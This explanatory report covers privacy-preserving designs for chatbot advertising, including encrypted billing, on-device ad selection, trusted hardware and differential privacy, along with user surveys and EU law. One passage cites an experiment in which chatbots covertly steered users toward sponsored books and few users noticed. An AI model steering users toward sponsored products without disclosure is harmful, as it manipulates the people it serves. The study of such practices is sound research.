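The encrypted report lets the network charge the right advertiser without learning which ad appeared. The browser sends 20 encrypted numbers, a 1 for the ad it showed and a 0 for each of the others. The network cannot read them, but a technique called homomorphic encryption lets it do arithmetic on them. It multiplies each number by the price of a view and adds the result to that ad's running total, so only the total for the ad that was shown increases. A separate organisation holds the key and decrypts only the totals, at the end of the billing period.

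The browser also sends a mathematical proof that exactly one of the numbers is a 1, so a dishonest browser cannot charge several advertisers at once. For 20 ads, the proofs take up about 6 kilobytes. A bigger drawback is that the network cannot see when an advertiser's budget has run out, so it has to estimate the date and absorb any loss.

Clicks remain visible, because the network needs them to detect fraud and advertisers would see them anyway. Toubiana and colleagues describe how an advertiser could exploit this by tagging an ad "wrist watches" while its text offers five dollars for a click. Anyone who clicks unknowingly reveals an interest in watches. The career coach's free salary guide in the earlier example works the same way.

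*Privad*, another early design, lets the device request ads on a broad interest, such as tennis, for people of a given region, language and gender. The request goes through an intermediary called the dealer, which can see who sent it but cannot read it. The ad seller then reads the request without learning who sent it. The seller sends every ad for that interest, and the device discards those that don't fit, such as ads for married people if the user is single.

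Privad can also hold an auction. The device scores each ad from 1 to 5 for how well it suits the user, and gives random scores to ads that don't apply. The dealer mixes these scores with other users' scores before the seller combines them with the bids. The user's privacy depends on the dealer and the seller not sharing what they know, so the designers suggest that privacy groups or regulators help run the dealer.

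In April 2019 Brave launched what it describes as the first working system of this kind. The browser regularly downloads a catalogue of ads for the user's whole country and matches them, on the device, to the user's browsing. Brave reported that people clicked on 9% of its ads, compared with 2% for conventional ones. But its users had chosen to see ads in return for rewards, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the matching works.

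A national catalogue suits a small ad business better than a large one. If each of OpenAI's 100,000 or more advertisers had ten one-kilobyte ads, every phone would have to store at least a gigabyte of ads and keep updating them as campaigns changed.

A shortlist like Adnostic's looks more practical for a chatbot. The server could use a topic label to choose 20 ads for running shoes, and a small model on the phone could pick one using memories stored only there. *LERA* offers some support for this, reporting that models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) chose better from a shortlist than from all 100 candidates. But even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the smaller model would fill about 2 gigabytes of a phone's memory and the larger one about 15.

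### Google's Privacy Sandbox

Google made the largest attempt to move ad selection into the browser. In 2019 it announced the Privacy Sandbox, a set of Chrome tools originally meant to replace third-party cookies, which let ad networks follow people across sites. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tools worked and measures how many sites used them.

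One tool, Topics, turned a person's recent browsing into broad interests. The browser gave some of these to ad companies that asked, and occasionally added a random one. An ad company might learn that someone was interested in running, but not which sites they had visited. Topics revealed more than Adnostic, which gives the network no information about a user's interests until they click.

Another tool, Protected Audience, let shops advertise to people who had already visited them. A shoe shop could have the browser add a visitor to a group for people who had looked at marathon shoes. When that person later opened a news site, the browser itself ran an auction among the groups it held and showed the winning ad. This was meant to stop the news site from learning about the shop visit.

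Neither tool fully prevented tracking. Researchers showed that an ad company could collect someone's topics over time and use them to recognise that person on another site. Others found hidden ways to pass information out of Protected Audience.

On 17 October 2025, Google announced that it would retire both tools and most of the rest of the Sandbox. *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) cites "low levels of adoption" and industry feedback about the technologies' value. The UK's competition regulator released Google from its commitments about the project the same day, according to AdExchanger's *Google Pulls The Plug On Topics, PAAPI And Other Major Privacy Sandbox*.

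The measurements support Google's account of low adoption. Grib and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week from June 2025 to January 2026. Protected Audience fell from about 8% of sites to almost none by early August, more than two months before the announcement. Topics was still on about 17% of the sites where the researchers could accept cookies in January. By then, only 41 of the 265 organisations that had enrolled to use the restricted tools were using any Sandbox tool.

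After Google decided in 2024 to keep third-party cookies, ad companies had little reason to switch to private tools that required extra engineering and supplied less data. A chatbot company runs both the chatbot and the ad system, so it could adopt a more private design without persuading hundreds of other firms. It would still have little incentive to do so if it could keep reading the full conversation.

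### Fetching an ad without revealing the request

Private information retrieval lets someone fetch an item from a database without revealing to the server which one, as *Privacy in Targeted Advertising* (2020) explains. The technique can use the same kind of encrypted arithmetic that Adnostic uses for billing.

Suppose a server holds four ads, each stored as a number, and a phone wants the third. The phone sends the encrypted digits 0, 0, 1, 0. The server multiplies each ad by the matching digit and adds up the results:

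0 × ad 1 + 0 × ad 2 + 1 × ad 3 + 0 × ad 4 = ad 3

The server sees only encrypted values, and only the phone can decrypt the answer. The server has to process every ad, because skipping one would reveal that the phone had not requested it. The server's work therefore grows with the size of the catalogue.

*PrivateFetch* (Mughees, Pestana and colleagues, 2021) applied this to advertising. The device first converts the user's interests into a bucket number, using a method that gives similar interests the same number. It then privately fetches the ads in that bucket. In a test, a device received 30 ads from a catalogue of more than a million in 40 seconds, using 192 kilobytes of data. The paper estimated that running the system would cost less than 1% of average ad revenue.

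A forty-second wait is acceptable if a browser fetches ads in advance, but not if the ad has to suit a message the user has just sent. Each query to a catalogue of 250,000 ads also needs about 10 seconds of server computation, so at two million queries a minute, a server farm would be processing about 333,000 queries at any moment. Mughees and colleagues say that their design cannot support real-time auctions. It also assumes that the server follows the protocol.

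Searching by meaning makes private retrieval harder still. An ordinary search of this kind moves through an index from one embedding to a closer one, and the path it takes reveals what the user is looking for. To hide the path, every search has to take the same number of steps. *PILLAR* (2026) points out that searches miss good matches if this number is too low and waste computation if it is too high. *MESS* (2026) compares several private search systems and rates three of them, Tiptoe, Wally and Pacmann, as accurate but not efficient.

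Private retrieval would make the most sense between the chatbot company and outside ad sellers. OpenAI could fetch ads from partners such as Magnite and PubMatic without revealing what it was looking for, but the partners would need to accept prices set in advance instead of bidding for each conversation.

### Sealing the conversation in hardware

A trusted execution environment can hide the conversation itself from the company that runs the chatbot. This hardware runs code in isolation and can prove to outsiders which code it is running. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes such a system. Meta announced Incognito Chat, a chatbot mode that uses the system, on 13 May 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

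The essay *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* explains how a message travels:

1. Before sending anything, the phone checks a cryptographic proof of which software the server is running. It compares this with a public log hosted by another company, Cloudflare.
2. The phone sends the encrypted message through a relay run by a third company, Fastly, which hides the user's internet address from Meta.
3. The approved software decrypts the message inside the isolated hardware, where neither Meta's staff nor the server's operating system can read it. The software writes an answer and keeps no copy of the message.

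Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute use the same general approach for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. By contrast, ChatGPT's "locked chats" use a PIN to stop someone who picks up the phone from reading them, but they are not end-to-end encrypted, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT now lets you lock sensitive chats behind a PIN*.

Because Meta cannot read Incognito chats, it cannot use them to target ads. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* suggests how a company could still make money from such a mode. The company would load ads into the sealed environment, where software would match them to the conversation. Only rough totals would leave the environment, such as how many people had seen an ad, with random noise added. The company would publish the code so that outsiders could check what information the software released.

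This design avoids the main drawbacks of the others. A large model can read the whole conversation while an auction runs beside it in real time, because the bids and the conversation are in the same place. Information could still leak in two ways. If the phone fetched the winning ad's picture from an ordinary server, the request would reveal which ad was chosen, so the picture would have to be sent with the encrypted answer. Clicking the ad would also take the user out of the sealed environment, a problem the essay does not resolve.

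The hardware has weaknesses too. Meta's system does not encrypt the connections between graphics chips or the memory of those chips. The chipmaker AMD does not guarantee protection against some attacks that infer secrets from a chip's behaviour. Outside researchers have only partial access to the material they need to check Meta's claims. An attack would still take far more effort than a query by an employee with access to a database of chats.

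Advertising companies already use this hardware for another purpose. AdExchanger's *Google Ads Will Now Use A Trusted Execution Environment By Default* describes confidential matching, which compares an advertiser's customer records with Google's inside an isolated environment. OpenAI could handle custom audiences this way, so that its staff never had access to an uploaded list. Its ad system would still need a list of the accounts that matched.

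OpenAI is building a safety tool for business customers that looks for signs of misuse across many interactions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026). The tool reports the type of activity it finds to OpenAI without revealing the prompts or replies. An ad system could similarly release a count without revealing any conversation, though OpenAI has not announced any such plan.

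Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, co-founder of the messaging app Signal, also runs its models in a trusted execution environment. Confer's operator cannot read the chats and does not use them to target ads, according to International Business Times UK's *Go Ahead, Tell It Everything*. Confer and Incognito Chat show that a company can run a chatbot without being able to read the conversations, but nobody appears to have added ads to such a chatbot.

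### Adding noise to the reports

Advertisers want to know how their ads performed, however a company chooses them. OpenAI gives advertisers totals, but an exact total can still expose someone. If an advertiser knows about 11 of the 12 people who clicked, it can tell from the total that one more person did.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding calibrated random noise. Its strength depends on a parameter usually written ε. Adding or removing any one person can change the probability of any report by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.5, a report is at most about 1.65 times as likely with a particular person's click as without it.

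The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes larger errors less likely. Its scale is the largest change one person can make to the count, divided by ε. If the system counts each user once and ε is 0.5, the scale is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is √2 × 2, or about 2.8 clicks.

| True count | Typical error | Error as a share of the count | Range of 95% of reports |
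|---|---|---|---|
| 12 clicks | 2.8 clicks | 24% | 6 to 18 |
| 1,200 clicks | 2.8 clicks | 0.24% | 1,194 to 1,206 |

The noise is the same size in both rows, so it hurts small advertisers far more. A local shoe shop that gets 12 clicks from one ad and 18 from another could easily get a report that ranks them in the wrong order. A national chain with 1,200 clicks would hardly notice the noise unless it divided them among 100 towns, which would leave it with 12 clicks in each and the same problem.

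Small counts are unreliable even without added noise. If an ad gets 12 clicks in a typical week, chance alone will move the figure by about 3.5 clicks from one week to the next, and the privacy noise raises this to about 4.5. The local shop could learn little from one week's results even without the noise, but with it the shop would have to wait longer to learn the same amount.

The amount of noise also depends on what is counted. If each user could add up to five clicks, the scale would be 10 and the typical error 14 clicks, more than the shop's total. An exact bill can also undo the protection, because if the shop pays a fixed $3 per click and is billed $36, it knows there were 12 clicks.

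This method hides individuals from advertisers but not from the company that counts the clicks. The device can hide them from the company too by adding the noise before it reports anything. In Brave's *Randomized Response for Private Advertising Analytics*, the browser answers a multiple-choice question truthfully one time in four and otherwise sends a random wrong answer.

With ten possible answers, each wrong answer is sent about 8.3% of the time and the true one 25%. If 11.7% of reports contain the answer "travel", Brave can estimate the true share as (11.7 − 8.3) ÷ (25 − 8.3), or about 20%. The typical error is about 0.6 percentage points with 100,000 reports but 6 points with 1,000, so this kind of privacy requires a large audience.

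Conversion measurement can start on the device too. Schmetz told AdExchanger that Brave's browser can record a click on a search ad and detect whether the user reaches the advertiser's "thank you" page 30 days later. Google's retired Attribution Reporting tool also linked ads to purchases in the browser and released only limited, noisy results. Google still supports work on a shared web standard for this at the World Wide Web Consortium, according to Chavez. A similar system for ChatGPT could replace the click tokens that let OpenAI match an individual purchase to an individual click.

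### When a private system is still invasive

Hogan and colleagues argue that this noise protects the wrong thing, or at least doesn't protect enough. Differential privacy hides whether any one person is in the data, but by design it allows conclusions about groups, and advertisers run campaigns to reach such conclusions.

In their example, a company that sells meal kits shows busy people who don't cook two versions of an ad, one with a toddler and one without. If the toddler ad does better, the company learns that many people in this audience probably have young children. It can then test whether those parents prefer healthy meals, and so on. Each report may satisfy differential privacy, but the company still builds up a detailed picture of the group.

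With a custom audience, the company also knows who is in the group. The employer in the earlier example could still notice that more of its staff were asking about leaving, even with noise of a few clicks or views added to the counts.

Hogan and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable under their assumptions. Any system that matches ads to people and gives advertisers usable results must reveal information about at least one attribute of the audience. With differential privacy, the advertiser just needs a larger campaign to learn it. This gives big advertisers another advantage, because they can learn more from noisy reports than a small shop can.

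If every useful system leaks some information about users, the amount leaked is not enough to distinguish acceptable systems from invasive ones. Contextual ads can, in the worst case, reveal as much as behavioural ads, yet people generally prefer them. A campaign for clothes might reveal as much about its audience as a campaign for therapy, but most people would mind the therapy campaign far more. People also care about the purpose, and are more comfortable when a dating service uses their relationship status to target an ad than when a divorce lawyer does.

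The researchers therefore use attribute privacy, a definition from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues. It protects a chosen fact about a group, such as the share of an audience who are parents, and requires enough noise to hide that fact's effect on the results.

In an invented example, 1,000 people see an ad, which parents click 3% of the time and others 1%. An audience of only parents would produce about 30 clicks, and one with no parents about 10. The noise therefore has to hide a difference of 20 clicks instead of one person's click. Increasing the earlier noise in proportion gives a typical error of about 57 clicks. With an audience of 100,000, the difference would be 2,000 clicks and the typical error about 5,700, so a larger campaign would no longer help the advertiser learn whether the audience were parents.

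That much noise would also make the report useless for most other purposes, so no useful system can protect every attribute this way. Someone has to decide which ones are sensitive enough to need it. The reporting system also needs information about how each ad was targeted, which most private reporting systems avoid collecting. A chatbot company already has this information, so OpenAI could give a shoe shop fairly precise figures and a therapist much vaguer ones.

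The approach is limited by the list of sensitive attributes and the company's ability to recognise them. The reporting system may classify an ad for trousers with a stretchy waist as ordinary clothing, even when the ad system targeted users based on signs of pregnancy.

### What stays exposed

None of these designs hides the ad itself. Even if a sealed system inferred that a user was pregnant and kept this from the company, an ad for maternity trousers would still reveal the inference to anyone who could see the screen, and a click could reveal it to the advertiser.

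If everything ran on the user's device, users wouldn't have to trust a server, but the strongest models are far too large for a phone. Users would have to accept weaker answers, or send their conversations to a server and rely on special hardware to keep them secret. The models that phones can run will improve, but the larger models people compare them with will improve too.

Private systems can also take advantage of people. Advertising an expensive loan to someone who is behind on rent would be just as harmful if a sealed environment chose the ad and nobody learned about the person's debts. Zaman and Garimella warn that chatbots could use inferred traits to decide who sees offers of credit, jobs or housing, and a private system could do that too.

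Secrecy makes it harder to detect practices such as showing loan ads in conversations about unpaid rent, because even the company may not be able to see which ads appeared in which conversations. A ban on such ads would have to be part of the sealed software. Outside auditors could then read the published code and test it with invented conversations, without seeing anyone's real ones.

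## What do users expect, and do the settings reflect it?

Surveys suggest that many people will put up with ads to keep a chatbot free. They are less comfortable when advertisers use personal information that people shared for another reason. ChatGPT lets users refuse some of these uses, but outside the EEA and Switzerland they probably have to find the setting and turn it off.

### Contextual integrity

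Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, published in 2004, holds that people share information in a particular setting, which has norms about where the information may go next. A flow that breaks those norms violates privacy, even if the information was never secret. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss their drinking with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer. The theory could also explain why an ad feels wrong when it is based on a user telling a chatbot that their marriage is ending, even though the user chose to share that information with the chatbot.

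The theory describes each flow using five parameters. *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists them as the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the terms on which the information moves. The table applies these parameters to three invented ads.

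| | Running shoes, below a question about running shoes | A one-bedroom flat, beside a recipe, a month after a talk about divorce | Running shoes, shown to a shop's past customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user | The user | The user |
| Sender | The user | The user, a month ago | The shop |
| Recipient | OpenAI's ad system | OpenAI's ad system | OpenAI's ad system |
| Information | A wish to buy shoes | A failing marriage | An email address and a past purchase |
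| Terms | Shared to get a recommendation now | Shared to get advice | Given to the shop for a receipt |

The ad below the question departs least from what users expect, because the user is shopping and search engines have long shown ads beside questions like this one. But an ad that uses only the current thread can still be out of place. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), later published as *Ads that Talk Back*, reports an experiment in which one participant found product links useful when asking about cleaning a bathroom but did not want them in a cover letter.

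The flat ad has the same sender and recipient as the shoe ad, but the user shared the information for a different purpose, in a conversation that has ended. Some people treat a new thread as a boundary. One person interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, had deliberately started a new conversation and did not want an earlier personal issue brought into it. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of 20 people using ChatGPT for software work, some participants liked it remembering a project but were less comfortable with it keeping personal information across unrelated chats.

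With the customer list, the user gave the seller an email address for a receipt and gave OpenAI the same address to log in. They sent OpenAI nothing about the purchase and may not expect the two companies to compare records.

The theory relies on norms, but norms for chatbots are only a few years old, and companies can change them. If ads based on old conversations became routine, people would learn to expect them. Nissenbaum therefore also asks whether a new practice serves the purposes of the setting. If ads made people stop asking chatbots for advice they needed, the practice would fail that test even if people had come to expect it.

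### Which uses people object to

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu et al., 2025) studied privacy norms among 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received their ChatGPT conversations, and rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate and how concerning each scenario was. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose, the subject of the conversations and whether the user had agreed.

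Respondents disliked most of the scenarios. The average rating was 38 for appropriateness and 67 for concern. Appropriateness was about 4 points lower when users were not told about the data collection than when they were asked in advance. It fell by 2 points if personal details were left in, and by just over 1 if the conversations were not anonymous. The purpose made no detectable difference. Personalised advertising scored 0.7 points lower than improving AI products, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points.

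Every scenario in the study involved giving conversations to another organisation, which OpenAI says it does not do for ads. People who already object to such sharing may not care much about the reason for it, which could explain why they didn't seem to mind advertising more than other uses. The study also found almost no difference between asking users in advance and only informing them, so a clear notice might matter nearly as much as a request for permission.

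Another part of the survey is closer to how ChatGPT's ads work. Participants were fairly willing to let chatbots use their chat history to give more personal answers (63 out of 100), but less willing to let them use it to improve product recommendations (47). The questions were worded slightly differently, but the drop is what contextual integrity would predict when the same information serves a new purpose.

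*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) showed 18 ChatGPT users what a language model could infer about them from their chat histories. Their ratings of 215 inferences included how comfortable they would be, from 1 to 5, with different uses of each one.

| Type of inference | The AI platform uses it to improve conversations | Advertisers use it to target ads |
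|---|---|---|
| All | 3.75 | 2.58 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 |

People were slightly more comfortable with the platform using an inference about their relationships than with advertisers using one about their interests. How an inference is used can therefore matter as much as how personal it is. When participants found an inference intrusive, their general comfort with it averaged 3.17 if they expected it and 1.74 if it surprised them. An ad for a flat beside a recipe could easily be both intrusive and surprising.

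The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI. The questions also don't quite match ChatGPT, where OpenAI uses the inference to choose an ad but never shares the inference with the advertiser. That arrangement falls between the two columns, and the study can't show whether people dislike the advertiser's access or the advertising itself.

Users react more strongly when health is involved. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) asked 211 British chatbot users about a company that sells insights from someone's health questions to advertisers, who then show that person ads for remedies. About 52% rated their concern 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 9% for using chats to train AI models. OpenAI promises not to sell such data, so this scenario is worse than its stated practice.

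### Will people accept ads?

The best argument for ads is that they pay for a service many people can't or won't buy. Several polls have asked users what they would do. *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, by the research firm Forrester, reports answers from its own online panel, which does not represent the wider population. Zappi's *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain* and an undated YouGov article cover people who already use AI tools. Pollster Will Johnson's *I'm one of America's top pollsters and I've got a warning* (2026) covers US adults in general but gives no sample size.

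| Poll | Who answered | Would accept ads | Would avoid them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester | 409 people in the US, UK and Canada | 83% would keep using free versions | 6% would switch to a paid plan |
| Zappi | Free users in a sample of 1,000 Americans | 60% would keep using free versions | 17% would pay and 17% would switch to another assistant |
| YouGov | Recent users in Britain | 21% if the tool stays free, and 45% depending on how intrusive the ads are | 21% would prefer a paid or limited version |
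| Johnson | US adults | 40% would choose free with ads | 8% would pay monthly |

Surveys that ask about approval get more negative answers. In an Ipsos poll of 1,085 US adults, 63% said ads would make them trust AI search results less, according to eMarketer's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing*. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a survey of only 48 people, of whom 65% called ads in chatbot replies unacceptable and 4% acceptable. Compare the Cloud's *Inside the AI ad economy* reports that 72% of US adults were concerned about companies using private AI chats to target ads, but that figure comes from the maker of the ad blocker Adblock Plus, which benefits from such worries.

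These results can all be true, because a person can dislike ads and still keep using a free chatbot. Attitudes also depend on whether people know about the ads. Tang and colleagues had 179 people use chatbots with or without personalised ads in the replies. With the stronger of two models, participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. When they learned about the ads, many called them manipulative. ChatGPT avoids this problem by labelling its ads and keeping them separate from its answers.

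A relevant ad may also annoy people less than a random one. Monteiro and colleagues found that people were more comfortable with inferences they considered useful, and one participant was willing to overlook "being a little creeped out" if the system saved time. Using past chats can also prevent pointless ads, like the hotel ad in OpenAI's Yosemite example. Some people interviewed for *Users' Activity Logs* (2026) liked tailored ads, but one complained that after a single search, everything began to relate to it.

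This is a good argument for allowing ads and making them relevant, but a weaker one for using past conversations by default, because the current question is often enough to choose a relevant ad.

No published survey appears to measure users' views on ads based on their current question separately from their views on ads based on their history. In the closest one, by Zappi, 25% of respondents said they would keep memory on but refuse ad targeting if assistants introduced ads, and another 27% said they would be less willing to use personalisation at all. Using memory for ads could therefore make the assistant less useful to people who respond by turning memory off.

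### What users can refuse

ChatGPT has no setting that turns off only contextual ads. Users who don't want them have to avoid all ads, either by paying for a higher plan or by accepting the tighter limits of the free ad-free option. Go subscribers can't use that option unless they cancel their subscription. Temporary Chats also have no ads, but that only helps people who know about them. Just 12 of the 20 participants in *Biased or Personalized?* were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat.

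Users can return to ads more easily than they can leave them. To go ad-free without paying, a user opens the ad controls, selects "Change plan to go ad-free", chooses "Reduce message limits" and confirms. That last option is named for what the user loses and doesn't mention the removal of ads. If they later run out of messages, a banner may offer a "Show ads" option just when they most want to continue. OpenAI has a reason to explain the trade-off, since ads pay for the extra messages, but the design repeatedly invites people to reconsider only in favor of ads.

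A strength of ChatGPT's settings is that users can refuse ads based on past conversations without losing messages. But one switch covers all past chats and memory, so users can't allow a conversation about hiking while excluding one about divorce. Monteiro and colleagues argue that a single opt-out doesn't match people's concerns, and suggest letting them correct or restrict individual inferences. They acknowledge that reviewing every inference would take effort, so a simple switch is still useful.

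The settings are least clear about customer lists that advertisers upload. OpenAI's help page for users mentions advertisers' "targeting selections" but does not explain that these can include such lists, or state whether turning off ads personalization removes someone from audiences built from them. It also describes the information used to show ads as staying "within ChatGPT", which gives users no reason to expect that a shop's customer records could affect which ads they see.

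People also look for controls in the conversation itself. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, about 60 people saw a disclosure link and only three or four clicked it, while roughly 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising. ChatGPT doesn't normally have access to the ads shown alongside it, so a user who types a complaint about one may not get a useful reply.

### How many people change a default?

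OpenAI does not appear to have published how many users turn off ads personalization. The closest evidence is about another setting, often on by default, that lets companies train models on people's chats. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, 15 of the 211 users (7%) had opted out. Only 61 (29%) knew they could, so about a quarter of those who knew had opted out. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a representative survey of 3,270 UK adults, also found that most were unaware of the option.

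Telling people about a setting can lead many of them to change it. Briefly's *As ChatGPT's growth slows, ads look like the next risky move* describes a survey of 117 ChatGPT users in an online community. 71% were unhappy about model training, and 40% of those immediately switched it off. That is about 28% of everyone asked, four times the share in the British survey. However, the community may have cared unusually strongly about privacy.

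Users could turn off ads personalization at a higher or lower rate than they opt out of training. People worry more about ads based on their health than about training, so they may have more reason to turn personalization off. But some may keep it on because they prefer relevant ads.

### Why inaction and continued use don't show consent

Suppose 10% of users want personalised ads enough to look for the switch, another 10% dislike them enough to look for it, and 80% never open the settings. If personalisation starts on, 90% of users will have it on. If it starts off, only 10% will. Neither figure measures how many users want personalised ads, because most users keep the default the company chose.

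People leave a setting unchanged for many reasons besides agreement. They may not know it exists or may misunderstand what it does. In the British survey, 10% thought that opting out of training would have no effect, and 36% thought that it would also remove what the model had already learned from them. Others disengage because managing settings takes effort. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "privacy fatigue", and Malki and colleagues warn against mistaking this resignation for apathy.

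Continued use is also weak evidence that people accept each part of a product. A person who keeps using ChatGPT has shown only that they prefer it as a whole to the alternatives they know about, and they may not know about every part of it. In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues described earlier, people were more satisfied with the chatbots than with the search engine, even though some of the chatbots were steering them towards sponsored books and few people noticed.

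People who confide in a chatbot may still care about privacy. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, yet 47% had asked ChatGPT for health or wellness advice. People also tell doctors sensitive things because they need help, and that doesn't mean they have agreed to ads based on their medical notes.

Asking users before using their past chats to personalise ads, with "yes" and "no" equally easy to choose, would be a better test of consent. If OpenAI brings personalised ads to the EEA and asks users there for permission first, the share who agree will be better evidence of what users want than the share elsewhere who never changed the setting.

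## What does the law require?

OpenAI has to ask people in Europe before it uses their past chats to choose ads, but it doesn't have to ask in most of the United States. EU law requires a justification for every use of personal data, whereas most US state privacy laws restrict targeted ads only when they draw on people's activity on other companies' sites. Neither EU law nor the state laws have a rule written for a conversation that lasts for months.

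### Consent and legitimate interests in the EU

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis to use personal data. For ads, this is usually consent or legitimate interests. Consent must be free, specific, informed and expressed by a clear action, so a switch that is on by default does not count. A company that relies on legitimate interests does not need the user's permission, but it must show that it has a lawful interest, that it needs the data to pursue it, and that the user's interests and rights do not outweigh that interest. That balance depends partly on what the user could reasonably expect.

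In Europe, OpenAI relies on consent for personalised ads and on legitimate interests for "generic" ads, which use the current chat. Its policy lists information from advertisers only among the data it uses with consent, so a European who refuses personalised ads should not see an ad because of a shop's customer list. OpenAI's help page does not make this clear. Cornelißen notes in *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026) that OpenAI also relies on legitimate interests to measure ads, and that the policy is the company's view of the law, not a regulator's.

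EU law left OpenAI little choice about personalised ads. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect it to use their data to personalise ads without their consent.

An ad matched to a single question is much easier to justify. Someone who asks about running shoes can expect an ad for running shoes, and the system needs the question to choose it. That justification is weaker for Ben, the user in an earlier example who has kept one thread going since January. An ad system does not need to read about his dispute with his landlord to advertise a winter coat, and he probably doesn't expect it to look that far back.

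A Court of Justice ruling from October 2024 supports a time limit. In the privacy campaigner Max Schrems's case against Meta, the court held that a social network may not use all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without any restriction on time or type of data. The case concerned profiles, but it relied on the principle of data minimisation, which applies to every use of personal data. OpenAI's policy sets no limit on the age of the chat that generic ads may draw on.

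Europeans can also object, without giving a reason, to a company using their data for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. It is unclear whether an ad matched to a conversation counts as direct marketing. If it does, a user could require OpenAI to choose ads without using the conversation, although ChatGPT has no setting for this.

#### Is the choice free?

Consent is not valid if people have no real choice. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (2026) cites a 2024 opinion by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The board found that most "consent or pay" offers fail this test, and recommended a free alternative without behavioural ads.

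Clara Westbrook, a privacy lawyer at Arbor Law, told Digiday that people on the cheaper plans could feel pressured to pay to avoid ads. That pressure is real, but the GDPR gives nobody a general right to a service without ads. For consent to be valid, people must be able to refuse personalised ads without a penalty. OpenAI's plan appears to meet this standard because people who refuse can keep using the free service with generic ads, though much will depend on how OpenAI words the request for consent.

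Ireland's Data Protection Commission would lead any investigation of OpenAI, because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in a case that was not about ads, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

### Sensitive conversations

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveals a person's health, sex life, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, and to some genetic and biometric data. A company may use such data only if an exception applies. Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions, so an advertiser-funded service would normally need explicit consent.

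The Court of Justice reads this protection broadly. In 2022 it held that the name of someone's partner can be sensitive, because a reader could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. In 2023, in the Facebook case, it held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive. In October 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even if the medicine is only probably for the customer.

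In the earlier example, a pregnancy was about 55% likely given three innocuous messages. Under the medicines ruling, a company could not escape Article 9 just by pointing out that it was unsure. The same applies to religion and voting preference, which Zaman and Garimella tried to predict from people's chat histories.

The ruling on mixed data creates a problem for long threads. If Ben mentioned a diagnosis in March, OpenAI may be unable to use the thread even for generic ads unless it can separate that message from the rest. The law may therefore require its sensitive-topic filter. The filter also has to process the diagnosis, and Article 9 contains no general exception for that, though a regulator would probably be lenient because the filter protects users.

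A reasonable objection to such a broad reading is that it would make almost any long conversation sensitive, because a language model could find something in it from which to guess at the person's health or beliefs. The court's cases involved stronger clues than a question about soft cheese. It has not decided how weak a clue can be, or whether it matters that nobody tried to make the inference.

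### Reading information from a device

A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires a company to get consent before storing information on someone's device or reading information from it, unless this is strictly necessary to provide a service the person requested. The rule applies even if the information is not personal.

Matching an ad to a conversation on OpenAI's servers probably doesn't trigger this rule, because the user has already sent the text there. Conversion measurement does trigger it, because OpenAI's conversion pixel saves a cookie in the visitor's browser. A European shop therefore needs its visitors' consent before loading the pixel. OpenAI passes much of this responsibility to advertisers, who guarantee under its data-protection terms, the *Ad Tools DPA*, that they have the necessary consents for the data they send. OpenAI decides independently how to use that data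 within those terms.

The rule is awkward for the more private designs described earlier. A system that stores a catalogue of ads and a profile on the user's phone would normally need consent, even if the profile never left the phone, while a server that reads the whole conversation may not need it under this law.

### Is ChatGPT a search engine or a platform?

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online intermediaries. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million.

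Whether a service counts as a search engine makes a large difference to which ad rules apply. The DSA bans targeting ads through profiling that uses sensitive data. It also bans showing ads based on profiling to people the service is reasonably certain are minors. In the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), both bans apply to "providers of online platforms". Other duties also cover very large search engines.

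| Rule in the DSA | Online platforms | Very large search engines |
|---|---|---|
| No ads profiled on sensitive data (Article 26(3)) | Yes | Not mentioned |
| No profile-based ads to known minors (Article 28(2)) | Yes | Not mentioned |
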